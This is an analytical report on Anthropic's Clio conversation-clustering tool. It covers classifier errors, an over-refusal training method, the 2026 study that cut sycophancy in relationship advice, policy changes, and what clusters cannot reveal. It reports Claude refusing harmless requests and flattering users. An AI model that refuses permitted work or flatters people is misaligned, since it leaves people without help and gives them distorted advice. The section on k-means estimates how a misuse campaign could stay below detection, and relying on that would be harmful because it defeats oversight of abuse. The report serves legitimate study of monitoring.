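Both groups of researchers recommend a set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal the mistakes that models share. Anthropic already had human ratings of 200 conversations, but it would need many more from unflagged traffic, where the missed violations are.

### What an average can hide

Tamkin and colleagues compared averages for clusters, and these can match even when the classifiers are wrong about individual conversations. If ten conversations in a cluster of 100 were harmful, and the classifiers missed all ten but flagged ten harmless ones, the flag rate would still equal the true rate of harm, 10%. The comparison would not show that every flag was wrong.

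An average concern score of 3 for a cluster could mean that every conversation was mildly worrying, or that half scored 1 and half scored 5. A flag rate of 50% would be ideal in the second case but might be far too high in the first.

The correlation of 0.71 therefore shows that the classifiers and Claude broadly agree on which subjects are risky, but not how often they agree about a particular user. Tamkin and colleagues had a score and a classifier result for every conversation, so they could have counted, for example, how many with a score of 5 had no flag, but they don't publish such a count.

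Averages are still useful for Anthropic's purpose. Learning that a classifier struggles with translations tells a developer what to fix, which a single misclassified conversation rarely does. Averaging many conversations also evens out some of Claude's random rating errors. The comparison is better for identifying kinds of mistakes than for measuring how many there are.

### Over-refusal is a different mistake

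All the errors so far are the classifiers'. Claude's own needless refusals need a different remedy, because they come from the way Anthropic trained Claude to respond. The two mistakes can occur separately or together:

| What happens to a harmless request | Claude answers | Claude refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags it | The user gets help, but staff may read the conversation | The user gets no help, and staff may read the conversation |
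| No classifier flags it | Nothing goes wrong | The user gets no help, and no flag draws attention to it |

Retraining a classifier to recognise fantasy battles would stop the false alarms about Dungeons & Dragons, but it would not make Claude more willing to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The two problems do overlap, because a flag can sometimes lead the system to steer or block Claude's answer, and a blocked answer may look like a refusal to the user.

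The paper reports no results on over-refusal. The best account comes from a 47-minute video interview with Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus, Miles McCain and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic released with the paper. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed the relevant passage on his blog the same day but did not say which of the four was speaking.

In the interview, Tamkin and colleagues say they can look for clusters with high refusal rates or high flag rates and decide whether the topic is harmless. If a cluster is "clearly an over-refusal", they can add examples on that topic to Claude's training data so that Claude refuses less often. Anthropic hires people to write these examples and has models generate more, rather than taking them from users' conversations.

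For instance, suppose Clio found a cluster of 2,000 conversations about the safe use of household cleaners, and Claude had refused 30% of the requests. An analyst would see the cluster's title and refusal rate and decide that people should be able to get this information. Writers would then produce new questions about bleach and ammonia, with the helpful answers Claude should have given. Anthropic would add these to the training data for a later model.

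A person has to decide whether the refusals in a cluster are needless, because a high refusal rate is sometimes right. Claude should refuse nearly everything in a cluster about building bombs, for example. The concern score might help to separate needless refusals from justified ones, but the risk that Claude makes the same mistake in both the refusal and the score is especially high here. If Claude refuses a question because toxic gas sounds dangerous, it may give the conversation a high concern score for the same reason, and the refusal will look justified.

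The analyst's decision also has a weakness, because it is about the topic as a whole and not the specific requests that Claude refused. Most people in the household-cleaner cluster may have wanted to avoid an accident, but some of the refused requests may have come from people who wanted to hurt someone. Those harmful requests are unlikely to explain most of the refusals if Claude refused 30% of the cluster, but they could explain nearly all of them if it refused only 2%, in which case training Claude to refuse less would be a mistake.

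### How privacy shaped the training data

The most direct way to correct over-refusals would be to collect the refused conversations, write better answers and train Claude on both. This would preserve the exact wording that caused the problem, but people would read users' messages, and the model might later repeat parts of them. In 2024 Anthropic's policy was not to train its generative models on users' conversations by default.

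Clio offered a way round this, because Anthropic can learn what to work on from a cluster's title without passing on anything a particular user wrote. The person hired to write questions about cleaning products doesn't need to know that a certain parent asked about them, or why.

However, the title may leave out what caused the refusals. Perhaps Claude answered most questions about cleaning products and refused only when the user mentioned a child. Writers who saw only the title might produce hundreds of questions that Claude already answered well. Anthropic could reduce this problem by trying the new questions on Claude and keeping only those it refused, but it's unclear from the interview passage whether the team did this.

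Privacy protections also limit which over-refusals the team can find. Willison reports that Tamkin and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 users in every cluster. If they applied that minimum when they looked for over-refusals, a problem that affected a few hundred beekeepers asking about pesticides would have appeared only if Clio had grouped them with other users. Even then, the refusals might not have raised the larger cluster's refusal rate enough for anyone to notice.

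The interview describes Anthropic's practice in December 2024. By spring 2026, some consumers had given Anthropic permission to use their data to improve its models. For those users, Anthropic may no longer need to rely on topics and newly written examples, but it has not said whether it now uses their conversations to correct over-refusals.

The interview passage clearly describes a method but gives only weak evidence of a result. Part of it is about what the team "can do" and part is about what it was already doing. It doesn't name any topic on which Claude had refused too often, or give refusal rates from before or after the new training data.

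## What evidence shows that Clio changed policies, classifiers or training?

Anthropic has documented one change to Claude's training that resulted from a study of users' conversations, and it credits Clio with helping staff close accounts. There is much less evidence that Clio changed the safety classifiers or the Usage Policy. The table lists what Anthropic has reported about each kind of change, including one meant to reduce sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise).

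| Change | What Anthropic has reported | Credit to Clio | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Three groups of accounts, plus some election-related ones | Direct | None, and no totals |
| Safety classifiers | Kinds of error, but no particular update | General | None |
| Safeguards for computer use | Unspecified refinements | Direct | None |
| Usage Policy on cybercrime | A new section in 2025 | Indirect, through a threat report | None |
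| Usage Policy on campaigning | A narrower ban in 2025 | None | None |
| Training against over-refusal | A method, but no topic | Direct, in an interview | None |
| Training against sycophancy | New training data in 2026 | Direct | Rate halved, cause uncertain |

The account closures are specific actions, though Anthropic has not said how many accounts it closed. It closed them under existing rules, so the closures show that Clio helped staff apply the rules, not that Clio changed them.

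### Known classifier errors, but no documented repair

Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's effect on the classifiers differently in their paper and their blog post. In the paper, they write that Clio's insights "can be used to continually improve safety classifiers". In the post, they write that Clio is "already helping us improve our safety measures", and they discuss the classifiers under the heading "Reducing false negatives and false positives".

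Neither the post nor the paper identifies a classifier that Anthropic had updated, though someone who read only the post would reasonably assume that Anthropic had corrected the errors with résumés and translations. The post also says Anthropic was still introducing Clio across its enforcement systems.

The dates support the paper's more cautious wording. The last conversations in the classifier study took place on 13 November 2024, 29 days before publication. In that time, staff would have had to analyse the clusters, write new training examples, retrain a classifier and test it on fresh conversations. They could have made a quick correction, but had little time to find out whether it worked.

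Anthropic writes in its March 2025 misuse report that each case of abuse fed into its wider set of controls. In its August 2025 account of its safeguards, it says that research using Clio "can inform the guardrails we build", and gives research on Claude's emotional effects as an example. Neither document gives a later error rate for any of the mistakes that Tamkin and colleagues found in 2024.

Field makes the most direct claim that detection changed. She writes that the research led Anthropic to step up its detection of "coordinated misuse" at the level of individual conversations, but she doesn't attribute this to a named employee or describe a new detector. The wording is also puzzling, because the spam network was important as an example of abuse that individual conversations don't reveal. She may have conflated two findings, the networks and the explicit stories that classifiers missed.

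Anthropic is sometimes much more specific about what it changed and why. After closing the account of a criminal who had used Claude to build and sell ransomware, Anthropic (2025) introduced new methods for detecting when someone uploads, modifies or generates malware. The company has not said how it found that account.

Anthropic gives two other examples in its account of its safeguards. Before launching computer use, the company found in tests that the feature could help spammers, so it added an option to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. It also worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated election information, and added a banner that sent users to TurboVote, a voter information service.

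In all three examples, Anthropic names a problem and the measure it took in response. It may well have made similar changes because of Clio. But a need for secrecy does not fully explain why it hasn't published an example of such a change, since it published these three.

### What a before-and-after test would look like

Anthropic could show that a classifier had improved without revealing how the classifier works. The following figures are invented. Suppose staff kept two fixed sets of test conversations, 500 requests to translate explicit text and 500 requests to write new explicit stories, and ran the classifier on both before and after an update:

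| Hypothetical test set | Caught before | Caught after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of explicit text | 200 (40%) | 425 (85%) | +45 points |
| New explicit stories | 400 (80%) | 415 (83%) | +3 points |

The stories matter because classifiers can improve for reasons unrelated to translation, such as a better underlying model. If the general improvement added about three points, the other 42 points probably came from work aimed at translations. This is an estimate, because a general improvement could help more on a task where the classifier started out worse.

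Staff would also need to check some harmless conversations. A classifier that flagged every translation would catch all 500 explicit ones, but it would also wrongly flag students' translations of poems.

Even after a good result, readers could credit Clio only if Anthropic also recorded where the idea for the update came from, because a user, an outside tester or an employee might have noticed the problem with translations first. A dated request from the team that ran Clio, followed by the update and the two sets of results, would show that Clio prompted the change. Anthropic has published the discovery of the errors but not the rest of this record.

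### The narrower ban on political campaigning

The Usage Policy is easier to check than the classifiers because anyone can compare its versions. In the June 2024 version, Anthropic prohibited users from promoting a candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. A resident who asked Claude for help with a letter urging a councillor to support a new cycle lane would have broken the rule, even if the letter was honest.

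Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August and effective a month later, narrowed the ban. The new rules prohibit political uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve targeting voters and campaigns. The cycle-lane letter should therefore be acceptable now, but a hundred such letters in the names of invented residents should not be.

Anthropic attributes the change to user complaints that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It does not mention Clio in the announcement.

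Clio could still have played a part. Tamkin and colleagues had found that most of the election activity Anthropic removed in 2024 was ordinary campaigning. The same year, Anthropic found through Clio that about two-thirds of election conversations asked for explanation or analysis. Both results would have been useful to someone deciding whether to keep a blanket ban, since they suggest that the ban mostly caught people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic also lists its "enforcement priorities" among the general reasons for the 2025 update, and Clio may have helped shape those.

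But the same results could have supported keeping the ban. If most violations were ordinary campaigning, the ban applied to the activity Anthropic had written it to prohibit. Deciding whether to allow campaigning requires a judgement about risk and free expression, which can't be made by counting conversations.

Anthropic's description of how it writes the policy doesn't support the claim that Clio changed it either. In August 2025, Anthropic said its rules were guided by a framework for considering physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to people's autonomy, and by testing by outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety. It listed Clio separately, under monitoring.

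### An indirect link to the rules on cybercrime

The same update contains the only documented connection between Clio and a change to the Usage Policy. Anthropic added a section listing prohibited attacks on computers and networks, and cited its March 2025 threat report as evidence of the risks. Clio was one of several tools that Anthropic credited in that report.

The connection is weak, because Anthropic did not separate Clio's contribution from that of the other tools. The update also gives a second reason for the new section, which is the spread of tools such as Claude Code that can carry out long tasks for a user. Anthropic would have had good reason to write rules for such tools even without Clio.

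The link to Clio is weaker still for the next revision, which Anthropic announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and which took effect on 12 November. Most of the changes clarify existing rules. A new section on deceptive campaigns, both commercial and political, combines prohibitions previously spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic says it drew on cases from its September 2026 threat report, in which state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic credits none of the cases in that report to Clio.

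*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) explains the revision for marketers. The revision covers networks of fake websites meant to influence search engines and AI chatbots, which sound much like the search engine spam that Clio exposed in 2024. The resemblance is not evidence that Clio influenced the revision, since Anthropic had prohibited spam before Clio found any.

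Rijo also reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. Anthropic has therefore loosened its political rules twice since 2024. In the 2026 announcement, it attributes its annual revisions to customers' feedback and changes in its models' abilities.

### What staff said about their influence

Field's December 2025 profile of the Societal Impacts team is the best outside account of how Anthropic uses Clio's results. Field reports that teams across the company use Clio for several purposes, including checking how well the safeguards are working and judging the results of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. An internal chat channel called Clio Alerts shows automatic notices of what each team is doing with the tool, and Deep Ganguli told Field that he often stares at it.

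Her clearest example of influence concerns the 2024 elections. The Societal Impacts team built the infrastructure and ran periodic analyses for Anthropic's safety team, which used the results to decide what to prioritise. Miles McCain, who described the arrangement, said the teams also sat a couple of rows of desks apart and shared a channel for raising concerns. Clio could plausibly affect decisions this way without leaving a public trace. For example, no policy document would record that someone saw a cluster and spent a week on impersonation of candidates instead of fundraising emails.

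However, most of the team told Field that they wanted Anthropic to use their research more, both to improve its models directly and to improve products such as the consumer chatbot and Claude Code. Ganguli met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they often discussed how the team could influence Anthropic's products more. These remarks are somewhat more credible because they run against the company's interest and the staff made them with public relations employees in the room.

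This does not mean that executives were ignoring the team. Ganguli said he had never felt unsupported in four years, and several members blamed a shortage of time and staff. But a year after Clio's publication, the people who knew it best still thought its influence on Claude itself needed to grow.

### A study that led to new training data

Five months later, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) described how the team's research had changed a model. A fault in Claude's behaviour, found in users' conversations, led to new training data. Anthropic refers only to its "privacy-preserving analysis tool", but it usually describes Clio this way, and Tamkin, McCain and Ganguli co-wrote the study.

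The team took a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. They used a classifier to find 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. They used another classifier to assess whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

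Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. It might agree that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but the team chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, or about 4,500 conversations, so roughly 1,100 of these were sycophantic, a third of all the sycophantic conversations.

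The team then looked for the cause. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

If those two rates held for every subject, the six extra percentage points of pushback in relationship conversations would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a point, but it was 16 points above the average. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else matters more. Anthropic suggests that hearing one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

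Anthropic identified ways in which users drew out sycophantic answers, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to construct artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic used this material in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

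The team tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, then graded what it wrote next. This is a demanding test because Claude tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

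### Did the new data cause the improvement?

Anthropic does not claim that it did. Many things change between models, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data for comparison.

Sycophancy also fell in conversations about other subjects, such as health and money, although the new data concerned only relationships. Anthropic interprets this as the effect of the new data generalizing to other subjects, which is plausible because agreeing too readily is much the same fault whatever the subject. But an unrelated change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic in general would have produced the same pattern. In the classifier example, the stories served as a comparison because the update was not meant to affect them. There is no clear comparison here because the new data may have affected every subject.

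A direct test would be to train a smaller model twice, with and without the relationship data, and keep everything else the same. If only the model trained with the data improved, Anthropic could attribute the gain to the data with some confidence. The test would cost far less than training a second Opus.

The test also used conversations from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Delighted or annoyed users are more likely to press it, so the halved rate may not apply to ordinary traffic. Because users had pressed the button, staff were allowed to read some of the conversations and check the grader's work, which they could not have done with Clio's usual sample. This check matters because the 2024 accuracy figures don't cover judgements about Claude's behaviour.

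Despite these doubts, the study is much stronger evidence than anything Anthropic has published about its classifiers. It describes the fault, how staff turned it into training data, which models received the data and what the result was. It shows that Anthropic used Clio's findings to train Claude, although how much they contributed to the improvement is uncertain.

The sycophancy result does not show that Claude now refuses fewer harmless requests, which is what the team had described using training data for in its 2024 interview. Reducing sycophancy can even make over-refusal worse, since a model that learns to resist users' pressure may also hold on to a mistaken refusal. Anthropic reports its safety tests in the system cards it releases with each new family of models. A lower refusal rate in a system card would be an improvement, but like the sycophancy result, it would not show which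 of the many changes to the model was responsible.

### Other sources of the same improvements

If Anthropic's classifiers flagged half as many harmless résumés as in 2024, that alone would not show that Clio led to the improvement. Clio found the error, but the company now has several other ways to learn about such mistakes and correct them.

Under its older privacy policy, Anthropic could already use the flagged conversations themselves for training. A developer can learn from a cluster title that résumés are causing trouble, but 500 wrongly flagged résumés contain the exact combinations of addresses, dates and employers that trigger the classifier by mistake.

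Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), announced on 28 August, gave the company access to far more conversations. People with Free, Pro and Max accounts could now let Anthropic train on their new conversations. If they agreed, it would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic promised that this would help make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". Tamkin and colleagues had hoped to get the same improvement from Clio, a less direct route than training on the conversations.

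Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the new terms changed the default, though Anthropic presented them as a choice for users. Anthropic could now train on conversations unless users disabled the setting, whereas previously it had done so only if they enabled it. Opt-out defaults usually produce much more data because many people never change them.

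Hierarchical summarisation is another alternative to Clio, particularly for finding harms that nobody had predicted. Anthropic gives the summarising model a list of possible harms but also tells it to flag plainly harmful activity that isn't on the list. The method can also expose click farms, which generate fake clicks or views. Anthropic describes it as a complement to Clio.

Missed violations would be a better test of Clio's influence than false alarms. Flagged conversations include résumés that a classifier flagged by mistake, but not translations that it missed, unless something else drew attention to them. Anthropic also had much less ordinary traffic to train on before its terms changed in August 2025. If its classifiers got better at catching translated explicit text between December 2024 and the following summer, Clio would therefore be a likely reason. Anthropic knew about the problem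 in December 2024, so it may have the figures to check this.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

All the evidence for these changes comes from Anthropic or from interviews with its employees. The company's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR was the first time outsiders could use Clio to study their own questions. Anthropic believes it was also the first time external researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

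Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the researchers' work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to remove material that might help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. The researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company. After about 60 days with the data, they shared their drafts, and Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of how Clio works. Anthropic has released the data they received, so others can check their conclusions.

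The arrangement still depended heavily on Anthropic, which chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and operated the system itself. The researchers wrote the questions and received cluster descriptions with counts, but no conversations.

Before giving the researchers the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster and withheld or edited those that described how users had bypassed its safeguards. They kept most clusters about misuse, such as people seeking advice on a prohibited activity, and gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

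| Research group | Clusters withheld or edited | Share of conversations in those clusters | Approximate number, if the share applies to all 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% | 10,700 |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% | 9,600 |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% | 7,400 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a conversation can appear in a different cluster for each open-ended question. In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. These figures do not measure how often users defeated the safeguards, because Clio's descriptions tend to overstate problems and a cluster about attempts to get around a rule may include many failed attempts.

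Anthropic had a sensible reason for the redactions, since a list of methods that work would help future abusers. But the redactions also removed the information that someone assessing the safeguards would most want to see. An outside researcher can learn that people asked Claude for help with fraud, but not which techniques they used to get it.

The pilot was much better suited to claims about how people use Claude. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks and keep consequential work for themselves. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, though they directed the work in nearly three-quarters of conversations. METR's project overlapped with a study by Anthropic's own economists, so the two teams could examine similar data and compare their conclusions. Percentages and cluster descriptions are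 enough for this kind of work if Claude has categorised the conversations reasonably well.

A researcher would need different records to test claims about safeguards. To check whether Clio improved a classifier, they would have to know which conversations the classifier flagged, which flags were correct, and when Anthropic updated the classifier. To check a ban, they would need evidence that the accounts belonged to one operator. None of the three projects was designed to study these questions. Even without redactions, the aggregation thresholds could have hidden a small network from the projects' researchers.

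The Oxford team's early results come closest to the subject. Users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. That could mean that Claude was refusing reasonable requests, but people also argue when a model rightly declines to help, and the pushback may sometimes come before the refusal or disagreement. A researcher who can't read the conversations can't tell these cases apart.

Misuse that appears in an outside study can still affect safeguards, because Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The outside researchers might not learn what the team did with the data, and Anthropic does not mention any resulting change in its account of the pilot.

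A test of safeguards could copy the timing of METR's study. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare how people worked before and after. Anthropic could do the same for a classifier update by giving outsiders the flag rate for each topic in the weeks before and after it, along with error rates from conversations that authorised staff had checked. Researchers could then see, without reading any résumés, whether the classifier had stopped flagging them.

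## What can Clio's clusters not reveal?

Even Anthropic's staff cannot see everything through Clio. Some gaps come from its privacy protections, and Anthropic closes most of these gaps when it uses Clio for enforcement. Others come from summarising and grouping conversations, and these remain for staff with full access.

| Limit | Cause | In enforcement use |
|---|---|---|
| Clio drops or merges small clusters | Privacy | Should no longer apply |
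| Summaries and titles omit names and organisations | Privacy | Probably still applies, but authorised staff can open the conversations |
| Nobody can read the conversations behind a doubtful title | Privacy | No longer applies to authorised staff |
| Most research leaves out business customers | Privacy | Partly applies, since staff can study some API traffic |
| A single serious misuse forms no cluster | Method | Still applies |
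| The text may not show what the user intends | Method | Still applies, though an account's other activity may help |
| Harm may happen outside the conversation | Method | Still applies |
| A missing cluster does not prove that an activity is absent | Method | Still applies |

### What the privacy protections hide

The minimum cluster size determines how rare an activity can be and still appear in the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep. With a minimum of 50, a run on 250,000 conversations would produce no separate cluster for any activity rarer than one conversation in 5,000. With the minimum of 500 that Anthropic used in 2025, the limit would be one in 500. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums, which will protect users better but also hide more activity.

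Merging small clusters keeps their conversations in the results but can hide what some of them are about. Suppose 30 people ask for help forging prescriptions and 40 ask what the abbreviations on a prescription mean. If Clio merged the two groups, the combined cluster's title might be "Help with medical prescriptions".

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on proper nouns may also stop them from identifying important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations. If 300 accounts asked for insulting messages to the same local journalist, the summaries would omit her name and look like other requests for insults, and Clio might scatter them across several clusters.

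The privacy auditor is more lenient about famous people. In its prompt, questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris score 5, the safest rating. But the auditor checks only the finished cluster descriptions, from which Claude should already have removed the names.

Turning off the auditor for enforcement work would therefore not restore the journalist's name or help Clio group the 300 requests. Authorised staff could find her name by opening the conversations, but they would first need a reason to look at the clusters containing them.

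### Why one dangerous conversation forms no cluster

Suppose one user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Clio has to put the request in some cluster, perhaps with 99 questions about microbiology coursework. If Claude gives the dangerous request a concern score of 5 and each of the others a 1, the cluster's average is only 1.04.

The title probably wouldn't mention the request either, because Claude is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, not one or two. Claude also reads only 50 of the 100 summaries when it names the cluster, so it has an even chance of missing the dangerous one. And if Clio sampled one conversation in 40, there would be a 97.5% chance that it never processed the request.

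Staff could search for individual conversations with a concern score of 5, but then they would be using Claude as a classifier and would not need the clusters. Anthropic already has safety classifiers for this. One of them, not Clio, flagged the virus research described in the September 2026 threat report.

### Why Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret

A small coordinated campaign can also disappear into a larger cluster. How small it has to be depends partly on k, the number of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues withheld k for this reason, though they published the sample sizes and dates of four runs.

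A hypothetical example shows how much k matters. In it, Clio sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 clusters, the sizes that Tamkin and colleagues assumed when they estimated costs. The other figures are invented. The sample contains one in 40 of a week's conversations. A marketing firm uses 12 accounts to request 600 fake reviews of dental clinics, and about 15 of these requests enter the sample, along with 125 honest requests for help with reviews of restaurants, hotels and other businesses.

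Splitting a cluster into groups of $m$ and $n$ conversations, with centres a distance $d$ apart, reduces the total squared distance that k-means tries to minimise by:

$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,d^2$$

Separating the 15 fake reviews from the 125 honest ones would reduce the total by about 13.4$d^2$. But k is fixed, so an extra cluster here means one fewer elsewhere. Splitting 200 recipe requests into 100 for soups and 100 for desserts, for example, would reduce the total by 50$d^2$. If the distances are equal, that is nearly four times the reduction from splitting the reviews.

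The fake reviews would therefore stay with the honest ones in a cluster of 140, which Claude might title "Write customer reviews for local businesses". About five of the 50 summaries Claude used to choose that title would come from the campaign, which is too few to change it.

The campaign would get its own cluster once the sample included about 83 of its requests, which means it would be sending roughly 3,300 a week. With a larger k, Clio would probably have split the recipes already. If the best remaining alternative were to divide a cluster of 100 in half, the campaign would get its own cluster at about 31 sampled requests, or 1,250 sent a week. A firm that knew k and the sampling rate could estimate this limit and stay below it.

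The firm's estimate would be rough, because it would have to guess how similar its requests were to honest ones, and k-means does not always find the best grouping. Keeping k secret gives only modest protection, because a cautious abuser can send fewer requests, or vary them more, without knowing k.

Anthropic has also released the clusters that outside researchers received in the 2026 pilot. Because Clio drops and merges small clusters, counting the released clusters gives only a minimum for k in those runs, and enforcement runs may use a different value. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how large a campaign must be before Clio is likely to reveal it.

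Using Clio for enforcement would not solve the problem in this example. Each of the 12 accounts would have only one or two conversations in the sample, so none would stand out. Staff who already suspected fake reviews could run Clio on all 5,600 review requests from that week, where 600 similar ones about dentists would be much easier to notice.

### Hidden intentions and harm elsewhere

Clio's clusters may not reveal whether users are lying about their purpose, because Claude summarises what users write. A security trainer and a fraudster might both ask for a convincing password-reset email "for a staff exercise". Anthropic instructs Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith, so both requests would probably get the same summary. When Clio is used for enforcement, Anthropic staff could check whether the same account had also asked how to imitate a bank's website.

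Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may miss misuse divided between models. If a fraudster uses Claude for an email and another company's model for a website, each company sees only half of the plan. Tamkin and colleagues also note that Claude can misread slang, sarcasm or references to recent news, so some summaries will be wrong even when the user is honest.

Clio also cannot show what happens after a conversation ends. A cluster about password-reset emails doesn't reveal whether anyone sent them or how many people gave away their passwords. In the malware case that Anthropic credited to Clio in 2025, the evidence that the malware had spread came from the scanning site VirusTotal.

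Anthropic has met the same limit in studies of ordinary use. Its *AI fluency index*, published in February 2026, covers 9,830 conversations and starts from a list of 24 behaviours that make work with AI safe and effective. Only 11 were visible in conversations. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work, take place outside them, and Anthropic considers them some of the most consequential.

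Other data could fill some of these gaps, but little is available. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that only researchers at the leading AI companies have detailed records of how people use these systems, which limits independent validation. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

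Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users had agreed to share. The conversations involve 52 models, including Claude. The platform can help researchers check claims about everyday use, but it is a poor source on abuse, because few spammers or fraudsters would volunteer their conversations.

### Why a missing cluster proves little

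Suppose staff want to know whether anyone is using Claude to impersonate election officials. They have Claude check 250,000 randomly chosen conversations, and it finds no cases. Even if Claude made no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as one in 83,000, at the 95% confidence level. On a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 12 cases daily.

A missing cluster is much weaker evidence of absence than a count of zero, because the sample could contain dozens of these conversations spread among clusters about letters, voting and local government. Abusers such as spammers can also try to avoid detection by surrounding each request with unrelated questions, so that Claude's two-sentence summary describes something else.

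Anthropic could measure this weakness by adding artificial campaigns of different sizes to a sample and recording how often Clio gave each one its own cluster. If Clio separated nearly every campaign of 200 conversations but few campaigns of 20, a missing cluster would at least be good evidence that the sample contained no large campaign of that kind. Tamkin and colleagues' tests on artificial conversations did not include small campaigns hidden among ordinary requests.

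### Anthropic's 2026 advice on reading clusters

Anthropic advised the outside researchers in its pilot to treat cluster names and descriptions as Claude's interpretations, not objective measurements. It published this guidance in August 2026.

In its prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". The guidance gives examples of how this can lead to exaggeration, such as labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". In safety work, this bias makes staff less likely to overlook real harm, but they will also see more false alarms.

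Clio can also report problems that don't exist when a question requires an answer for every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a sedentary hobby. Similarly, if staff asked "What did Claude do wrong?" about 250,000 conversations, they would get 250,000 faults, many of them trivial or imaginary. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

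Cluster sizes are unreliable because Clio can group the same conversations differently each time it runs. It might put 600 conversations about forged documents in one cluster on the first run and split them equally among three on the second. An analyst who compared only the largest cluster from each run would wrongly conclude that the activity had fallen by two-thirds.

About 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, which makes the counts even less accurate. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then for help reading a partner's private messages, Clio counts the conversation under only one of those topics.

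These errors matter less when staff use a cluster as a lead than when they use it as a count. Suppose a cluster titled "Provide uncredentialed legal advice" contains 2,000 conversations, and authorised staff read 50 of them and find five in which Claude gave dangerous advice. The cluster has led staff to a real problem. But anyone who reported 2,000 cases of dangerous advice would overstate the number in that cluster about tenfold and miss any cases in other clusters.

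When Clio is used for research, nobody could read the 50 conversations and discover the mistake, so Anthropic strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Clusters are better for showing what kinds of conversation make up a category that researchers have counted separately.

### Customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep

Clio can group only the conversations that Anthropic has stored. For customers with zero data retention, Anthropic stores conversations only where necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers. Anthropic may therefore know that a classifier flagged a request but have no text for Clio to summarise.

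Someone who stole a company's login details could spread a break-in over dozens of sessions, and each session would look like routine maintenance to a classifier that checked one request at a time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a new monitoring system, explains that detecting such misuse requires keeping data long enough to compare activity across sessions and accounts.

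Anthropic had first tried keeping the data itself. On 9 June 2026, it introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the change applied only to organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through cloud providers. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models under this policy.

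Anthropic developed the compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. A bank, for example, can store its employees' conversations with Claude in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alerts to the bank, whose staff decide what to do.

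Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything, but the bank takes on more work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers must now provide staff to handle the alerts.

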